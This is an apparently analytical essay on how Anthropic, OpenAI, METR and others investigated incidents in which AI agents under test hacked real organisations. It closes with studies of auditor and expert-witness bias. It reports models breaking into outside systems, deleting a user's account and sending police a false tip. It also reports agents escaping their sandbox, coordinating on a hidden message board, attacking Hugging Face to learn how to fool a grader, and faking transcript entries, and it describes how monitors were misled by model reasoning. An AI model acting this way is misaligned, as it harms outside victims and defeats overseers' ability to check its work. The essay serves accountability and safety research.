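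The July report included evidence against this diagnosis, so readers could have disputed it from the start. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation and worked hard to publish the software. Anthropic conceded that this fell short of how it wanted the model to behave, whatever the model believed.

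By 31 August, Anthropic's diagnosis had changed. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the intrusions to a failure of operational security and also to two failures of alignment. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic's full assessment on 9 September called these failures biased reasoning and recklessness.

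### What the reruns showed

In September Anthropic wrote that, in its hurry to disclose the incidents, it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". For the second account it relied much more on resampling, or rerunning the model many times on an edited transcript. If the model stops when edits make the target look more real, its belief that it was in a simulation was probably driving its behaviour. If it continues, the belief mattered less than its chain of thought suggests.

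In some reruns, the researchers added signs that the system was real just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software. The signs raised the share of reruns in which the model remarked that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without them. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, though it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

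The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly said so at only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but not after it had committed to a plan.

Follow-up questions gave similar results. Soon after the model settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might be affecting the real world, but almost none did by the time it published the software. The model's internal activations were weaker evidence. In 44 of the 234 places where the model described its surroundings as simulated, the output of the tool that translates activations into words suggested that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treated this as inconclusive.

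Reruns of the research model weakened the July account most, because that model's decision to stop had been the main reason for optimism. Researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, and it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky. When told that it could end a broken task without penalty, however, the model always quit within four turns of losing its original target.

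Opus 4.7 looked somewhat better in the second analysis. In July Anthropic had said it was the only model that kept attacking after learning that its target was probably real. The reruns suggest that it thought it had permission. Extra proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%. An instruction from the operator cut that share to zero. The model was still reckless, since it questioned whether it was authorized in only 1.5% of reruns.

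The damage, however, looked worse in the September report. The July report described Opus 4.7 as extracting information. The September report added that it had altered records and deleted a user's account.

These experiments have weaknesses. Each rerun started from a log that already contained the model's earlier misbehaviour, and a Claude model often simulated the outside systems. Claude models also graded most of the results, and the researchers could not check them all by hand. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. Its main finding about Mythos 5 is such a comparison, so it is fairly reliable. The July statement about what the models believed was not based on any test.

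### Whether newer models are safer

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents and ran eight of its models through them. One simulation gave the model a hacking exercise that it could not solve within the rules, and the researchers counted how often the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Another gave the model ordinary technical work that it could finish only by testing or breaking the limits of its environment.

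| Model | Did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise | Tried to get out of its environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest models at the time, did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasised, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to try to leave its environment, but its own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. Outsiders can catch slips like this only because Anthropic published the figures. Anthropic cautioned against using these tests to rank models precisely.

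A bigger problem is that the incidents were simulated. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so the test can't show what they would do if they reached a real company by accident.

AISI, the UK government's testing institute, had its own evidence on this from the tests it disclosed in August. On 23 October it published an independent report on them, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in the tests. But they disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. A developer would prefer the first explanation, so anyone who read only the developer's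 account might not learn how much the second still mattered.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found mild forms in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, such as a model deciding to break a rule because the tests wouldn't check it. The rate did not rise as training went on, so reinforcement learning did not seem to be rewarding this reasoning directly.

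A rarer pattern more closely resembled the Mythos 5 intrusion. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning, correctly, that a website or application was simulated. Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly on simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure, which is plausible but unproven.

The test Anthropic built to measure biased reasoning doesn't fully explain the case either. Mythos 5 showed the problem most severely, yet it averaged about 4 on a scale where 10 is worst, slightly better than Opus 4.7.

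Anthropic did identify one of its own decisions that probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training because it doubted their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that removing the tasks was a mistake.

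To check, the researchers resumed training from a midway point with a wider range of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is fairly good evidence that the exercises help. It doesn't show exactly what the first version would have done, because the wider set included exercises that Anthropic didn't have at the time.

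This admission is the best part of the September account, because it explains a choice Anthropic made, and an outsider would hardly have known to ask about the discarded version. But in the opening summary, Anthropic reports only that it found no single root cause. The admission comes thousands of words later, so a reader who stopped at the summary would miss it.

In the August post, Anthropic also acknowledged problems with how it had managed training. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. When Anthropic froze changes for about a month starting in April, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use, including some tasks that a model could cheat on.

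Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on such cheatable tasks. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. So rewarding a model for cheating can lead to this kind of behaviour, although Anthropic did not show that such rewards had caused its own models' intrusions.

The August post also reported that Anthropic had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of runs. This could make a model's stated reasons less reliable, and they were the evidence Anthropic's researchers trusted most in their investigation.

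### The transcripts that the first search missed

The July report gave the impression of a complete search. It described 141,006 runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". In September, Anthropic described them as the runs in which the company had believed internet access was possible. It had relied on AI agents for the search, partly because there were so many transcripts and partly to disclose quickly, and the agents had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

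The fourth intrusion was by an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff found it in this set in August while assembling files for METR. It dated from January, three months before the earliest case in the July report.

This incident was awkward for Anthropic in a different way, because a fault in its own harness prevented the model from ending the run. The model had accidentally cut itself off from its target, recognised that it could no longer do the task, and tried to give up. It tried seven more times, but it also broke into an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information. Anthropic was less worried about this model than about the others and studied it less closely, but the harness fault weakens any account that blames only Irregular's environment and the model.

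The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also dates the discovery of the fourth case to August. Anthropic's 31 August post still discussed three incidents from its own testing. Because the company didn't give an exact date for the discovery, readers can't tell whether it knew of the fourth case by then. If it did, it may have wanted to notify the victim before disclosing the case.

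After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its security tests, other evaluations and training. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Checking that a search finds the known cases is sensible, but there were only four. A search that caught only half of such intrusions would still catch all four about one time in 16. The known cases were also similar, since all came from tests that the same partner had built, so a search that does well on them could do worse on unfamiliar intrusions.

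Using Claude to review Claude adds another risk. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts after the fact, would have caught the intrusions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But hiding the reasoning won't always work, because the monitor caught the research model only after that model wrote about the harm it had done.

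The reviewer in the large search found the Mythos 5 run, so the same reasoning didn't mislead it there. It might still miss a run in which the model gives a more convincing justification, and outsiders who use the developer's model to read transcripts face the same problem.

### The October report

A month later Anthropic disclosed other cases, which it judged much less severe than the intrusions, with minimal effects in the real world. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and on their own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

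Claude Haiku 4.5 used the sensitive form to send a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. The model landed on a page about an unsolved murder and wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

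Anthropic kept the organisations anonymous, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police gave the date, 18 July, and said their system had flagged the tip as spam and that nobody had investigated it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic published its first report on the intrusions 12 days after the tip. That report covered cybersecurity tests, so a web-browsing exercise was outside its scope. The much broader search of 481 million transcripts also did not reveal the tip, either because the run was not among those transcripts or because the search did not flag it as a problem. The September statement that there were no other cases "of similar or worse severity" can still be true, but it was a narrower assurance than a reader might have thought.

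Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Self-correction or the prospect of an outsider

Defenders of self-investigation can cite much of this record. Anthropic found all four intrusions itself and replaced its initial explanation with a less favorable one. It also disclosed choosing the more usable version of Mythos 5 over one that did slightly better on alignment tests, which a company worried only about its image would have left out.

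But Anthropic also knew that somebody else was likely to read the logs. It said in its July report that it was discussing a review with METR that would include all the transcripts, so staff working on the second account had a practical reason to fix a weak explanation before METR found it.

The prospect of outside review clearly helped uncover the fourth intrusion. Anthropic's own staff found the missing transcripts because they were preparing files for METR, and the contents led Anthropic to widen its search. The first search was also prompted from outside. Anthropic had had the runs in its records for months but went through them only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

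It is harder to say why Anthropic changed its diagnosis. In August it had more time, was expecting METR's involvement and had new evidence, any of which could have been enough. The new evidence came from AISI, which disclosed its own incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August. Anthropic later counted unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain the model's actions.

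An investigator would need Anthropic's drafts and internal discussions from August to separate them, or a similar incident that the company examined without expecting a reviewer. The closest case is its 2025 postmortem on Claude's three bugs, but the company then faced thousands of annoyed customers instead of a reviewer. The record does establish that a developer can publish an accurate timeline alongside a mistaken cause. Anthropic had the logs and the models in July, but it hadn't yet run the experiments that would have tested its explanation.

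### METR's investigation

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four intrusions. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees had permission to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. Anthropic said it meant to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

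These access terms are generous, but the announcement does not say who controls the final text, or whether Anthropic has the same right to redact it that it had with METR's November assessment.

METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November. The delay may only mean that the work is slow, as METR had predicted full investigations would be. The reviews of Anthropic that METR published in October and November covered other questions.

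Until METR publishes, nearly all the evidence about these four intrusions comes from Anthropic. Outsiders can check its reading of the Mythos 5 run because it has released that transcript, but they can't check whether the 481 million transcripts were the right ones to search, or how two companies came to run hacking exercises on the open internet for months without noticing.

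## Three accounts of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is easier to check than Anthropic's intrusions, because the victim, the developer and a group of invited reviewers all wrote about it at length within seven weeks. They broadly agree on what OpenAI's agents did, but differ on why the agents did it and whether they managed to falsify the records.

### The attack

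In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block such work. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

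The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. On 8 July they began using it as a message board and also exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. The next morning it got a Hugging Face server to reveal private data, and other agents joined the attack, about 700 in all. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

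When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that unknown AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI had not noticed that the agents were its own, and got in touch as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity in its own systems led OpenAI to files the agents had stored, including Hugging Face credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk by OpenAI staff, reports that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July.

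### What each investigator could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that AI agents had run from start to finish, but the company did not know whose agents they were. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they were full of real attack code. So the staff ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days.

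A longer technical timeline, which Willison (2026) called "extremely detailed", followed in late July. Hugging Face's logs were good evidence of what the agents did inside its systems, but Hugging Face could not see how the agents had escaped from OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August. It had access to its own logs, training records and staff, so it could trace events as far back as April. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page account the same day, based mainly on the agents' transcripts and the contents of the message board.

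| Account | Main evidence | Period | What only this account adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own server logs | The break-in | Code and other evidence from the systems under attack |
| OpenAI | Logs, training records, staff | April to July | Missed warnings, the behaviour's origins in training, planned fixes |
| METR and Redwood | Transcripts, message board, nine researchers | Mostly 7 to 13 July | The agents' reasons, how they organised, successful fakes in their transcripts |

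Before the review, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. The reviewers answered that question much better than OpenAI did. They found that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

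Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher from somebody else's account to ask for data, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, even though that second agent was also taking part in the hacking. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

OpenAI's report quotes almost nothing that the agents wrote. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report also omits the prompt OpenAI gave them. But the reviewers summarise the prompt, in which OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

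### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's account is the most useful of the three on the company's own mistakes. These look bad, and Axios put them in the headline of *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Agents began leaving messages in the package service in May, during training. In the first message, an agent asked others for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the service as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the service to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

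On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight that night.

OpenAI writes that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although its staff had identified the board a week earlier. OpenAI does not explain why the staff let the test continue, why the leaders didn't learn what the staff had found, or who approved the restart. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

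OpenAI also looked for the origin of the behaviour in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from the relevant training runs and found that both this kind of cheating and attempts to probe systems the agents weren't supposed to touch had become more common as training went on. This is a plausible explanation of where the agents learned the behaviour, and one that few companies would want to publish, but no outsider has checked it.

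The same goes for the more flattering parts of the report. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also says that in a later test, agents attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they had the instructions and software used in customers' versions. Both claims may be true, but by then OpenAI knew exactly which behaviour its safeguards had to catch.

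### Stealing answers or fooling the scorer

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online, and that they attacked Hugging Face to find or steal the answers. It calls this cheating reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn its reward. Fortune (2026) gave the same motive in its summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

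METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how an automated scorer they believed would read their transcripts worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected the scorer to fail anyone who had obtained a flag the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and passed.

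The order of events is good evidence for METR's view, since agents that can already produce the answers have little reason to steal them. The reviewers also used an AI model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest period. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60% with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or records. The reviewers did not have time to check the labels carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. So the scorer was probably the main motive, but the 60% figure is much weaker evidence for this than the order of events.

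The agents downloaded private files from Hugging Face that belonged to CyberGym, a similar set of hacking tasks. The files might have contained answers, clues to the scoring, or both, so they don't show which the agents wanted. Hugging Face could see agents downloading test data, and from that it was natural to suppose they wanted the answers.

OpenAI had less excuse, because it had the transcripts and had read the reviewers' drafts, and it writes that their work informed its own analysis. Elsewhere in its report, it acknowledges that the agents tried to make the evaluator think they had not cheated, but it never gives this as the reason they attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers could not object before publication because OpenAI had not shown them its report.

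What OpenAI should fix depends on the agents' motive. If they wanted answers, removing the impossible tasks and keeping solutions out of reach would help. If they broke into another company to learn how to deceive a grader, OpenAI also has to worry about how its models treat anyone or anything that checks their work.

### Whether the agents altered the records

The two reports from 26 August also seem to contradict each other about the evidence. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate the records affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. METR found faked entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had supplied.

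OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different log, or OpenAI may have been referring only to attempts during training. Neither report explains the difference. OpenAI could have explained it, because it received the reviewers' draft, which included this finding, a week before both reports came out.

All the fakes the reviewers found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but they acknowledge that successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. So investigators of AI agents need a second record that the agents could not reach. Hugging Face's logs partly met this need, and the reviewers used the company's timeline to confirm when the agents lost access.

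The reports also disagree about how many valid Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. OpenAI says 14, while the reviewers say two. The difference is minor, but it shows that even long and careful reports can get details wrong.

### The reviewers' terms

The reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. They had seven questions to answer:

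- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had proposed for such investigations the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was worth asking because the impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating. But it was also more comfortable for OpenAI than the questions the company left out. The reviewers could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or whether similar incidents had happened before. They also could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its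 planned fixes.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. On-call staff decided to let the test continue on 27 June, within that period, but none of the seven questions covered their decision. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before the restart in July.

These limits weakened even the answers the reviewers could give. Agents often followed orders from strangers on the message board, and an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, but the reviewers could not pursue this. OpenAI later wrote that it believed the unauthorised communication had grown out of that training. The public has no independent confirmation of that explanation.

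OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the deactivated research model either. Restricting access to a model that had just attacked another company was sensible, but it prevented reruns like the ones that had changed Anthropic's mind about its intrusions. The reviewers' account of the agents' motives therefore relies on what the agents wrote, although the order of events supports it.

METR used its $400,000 of free credit to read OpenAI's evidence, so the credit was not really a gift. But it let OpenAI control how fast METR could work. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised METR's limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute.

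OpenAI used its right to redact. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model. It commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of the drafts, and the reviewers made changes in response.

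### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The reviewers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 others and the full message board, though the board arrived late on the last day. On 1 August they sent OpenAI a draft in which they said they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the evidence was.

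OpenAI invited the reviewers back on 5 and 6 August to work on the same material. This time they checked how much was missing from the transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

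OpenAI then collected a much larger set and invited them back again.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the reviewers could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Most of the activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They had a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board |

When the reviewers repeated their test on the third visit, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and attributed six more to an agent in the set. They discovered only then that agents had successfully faked parts of their transcripts, and they could finally follow the big projects on the board from one agent to the next.

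The smaller set was biased, even if nobody intended it, because OpenAI had assembled it by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. That sample was good for studying the break-in but likely to miss agents doing something else, such as working out how to fake a log. For the final set, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from those dates that mentioned the message board.

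The 70,000 messages on the board gave the reviewers an independent list of events, much like the nurse's list of patients at Massachusetts General. They were lucky to have one, because agents that attack something on their own don't leave such a record.

OpenAI deserves credit for replicating a test that made its own evidence look inadequate, and for then supplying the missing data, which it could have refused to do. On 3 August the reviewers had asked for broader data but said they were also willing to publish without it, provided they stated the limits. OpenAI at first chose to have them publish without it, saying that the full data would take too long to assemble. If it had kept to that choice, the public would have got a report based on less than a third of the activity.

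### Reading the logs with a model that took part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not have read them in six days. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although about 5% of the attacking agents were also copies of Sol.

Its first problem was ordinary unreliability. One copy left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for faked log entries missed those of the agent that had founded the message board. The copies also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting what mattered most. METR thinks a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

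The reviewers also found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent in the transcript". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, and had described the code as harmless diagnostics. The copy of Sol that wrote this up did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second copy to check, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh. It argued that the agent had approval from the message board, which consisted of the other attackers, and might also have had the owner's approval.

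The reviewers had no specific evidence that Sol was lying to them. They could not rule it out, though, because other copies of the same model had just cooperated in an attack they knew was out of bounds.

Sol was mostly judging a related model, since about nine in ten of the transcripts in the final set came from the research model. But the evidence does not establish that Sol was lenient because of that relationship. Any model that reads a long justification may start to accept it. Anthropic's experience suggests this explanation, because its Claude monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once the researchers hid Mythos 5's reasoning. A monitor that favored its own family would probably have stayed lenient either way.

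Investigators could test this fairly easily. They could have people grade a sample of transcripts from Sol and the research model, then compare Sol's judgments of its own transcripts with its judgments of the research model's. They could also give the same sample to another developer's model. OpenAI might refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor, but investigators could instead run a downloadable model on OpenAI's own computers, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 suggests.

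Until someone does this, the review deserves more trust where it reports misconduct than where it clears the agents. A lenient reader that reports faked logs has probably found some, and people can check the entries, but one that finds little sign of agents trying to deceive humans may have excused what it saw. The reviewers present that finding cautiously for this reason. OpenAI's similar conclusion is weak confirmation because OpenAI drew partly on the reviewers' work and had studied the same agents.

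The reviewers also needed OpenAI's help to use Sol. Safety filters initially interfered, as they had at Hugging Face, and OpenAI gave the reviewers a version without the filters. An investigator the developer hadn't invited might have had to work without that version or use a weaker model.

### Wanting to be invited back

The reviewers admit in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that concern about future invitations affected their drafting. They write that they stand by their conclusions.

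Both statements can be true. The reviewers probably did not change a number to please OpenAI, but they may well have chosen a milder word, moved a criticism further down or decided not to contest a redaction. OpenAI was commenting on emphasis and tone at the time. METR does not say which passages the worry affected. It could have let readers judge by publishing a list of the changes it made after OpenAI's comments, though OpenAI would have had to agree to that too.

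The report gives some reason to believe the investigators. They contradicted OpenAI on the motive and reported faked entries in logs where OpenAI reported no effect. They also included a footnote saying how much they had not been allowed to investigate, which people eager to please OpenAI would have left out.

The report thanks OpenAI repeatedly and calls the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations. Arnold and Llerena object that the exercise depended on OpenAI's consent. The reviewers can answer that they got over a thousand unredacted transcripts while the company was still investigating, and that without them the public would probably still believe the agents were just stealing answers.

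That is a strong defence of having done the review, but other developers could now cite it as a precedent for giving outsiders only six days with the transcripts and keeping training, safeguards and management decisions for their own reports. In this case, that left OpenAI as the only source on why its staff let the test continue after seeing the message board on 27 June, and OpenAI has not explained it.

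## What experiments show about reviewers' independence and reliability

METR's reviewers admitted that concern about future invitations had affected how they wrote about the Hugging Face attack. One review can't show how much this matters, because nobody knows what the same people would have written without that concern. Researchers in other fields have measured such effects by changing who hires a reviewer, or who the reviewer thinks is paying, and comparing the reports.

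### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest test comes from Gujarat, an industrial Indian state whose High Court introduced outside pollution audits in 1996. Plants that could pollute heavily have to submit an audit every year, based on three visits at which the auditor samples air and water. Originally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Hardly anyone checked the auditors' reports, although the rules were strict on paper. Each team needed four qualified members and could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm couldn't keep the same client for more than three years running. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its licence. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants could shop around and paid about 24,000 (roughly $480) on average. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

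Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
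- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Toward the end of the experiment, the colleges also measured pollution at some of the plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for dust from their boilers, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

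Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to do this. They still weren't perfectly honest, since 39% of their dust readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

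Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them. So the improvement did not depend on finding auditors who were more honest. This is encouraging for AI, where there may be few other reviewers.

The researchers changed several things together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. Firms whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised checks could happen there too. But neither comparison was randomised. The researchers also expected each change's effect to depend on the others. For example, if plants still choose their auditors, an auditor can profit from a reputation for leniency even when somebody occasionally checks its work.

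The experiment is less informative about how far a developer's influence distorts an AI investigation. Many of the Gujarat auditors were apparently making up numbers, which is much worse than softening a sentence. Their work was also easier to check, because a second team could measure the same chimney. There is no similar measurement of why a model attacked a company, though a second team can recount the transcripts or test whether any are missing, as METR did with its 100 random messages.

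### Experts who take their client's side

A reviewer can favour a client without making anything up. Murrie and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts received free training on two standard scales for assessing how dangerous an offender is. Three weeks later they came back to score files for $100 each, supposedly for a large legal case. A real lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes about the case from one side's point of view and then left. Only four experts guessed that it was an experiment.

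Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. According to Pacific Standard, their scores on a psychopathy checklist were about three points higher on average. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs, whereas ordinary disagreement would have produced a gap like that in fewer than 3%. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* points out that not every expert was biased.

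The experts were poor judges of their own bias. The researchers later sent them their scores for comparison with the others'. When asked who was most vulnerable to taking sides, the experts generally named people unlike themselves. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. METR's reviewers write that they stand by their conclusions despite worrying about future invitations. They are surely sincere, but people in their position may not be able to tell whether that worry has biased them.

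According to Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training*, the bias was weaker on the other scale, which is more structured and leaves less to the expert's judgment. A reviewer has less room to favour anyone when answering "did the staff who saw the alert have authority to stop the test?" than when deciding whether the company "responded appropriately".

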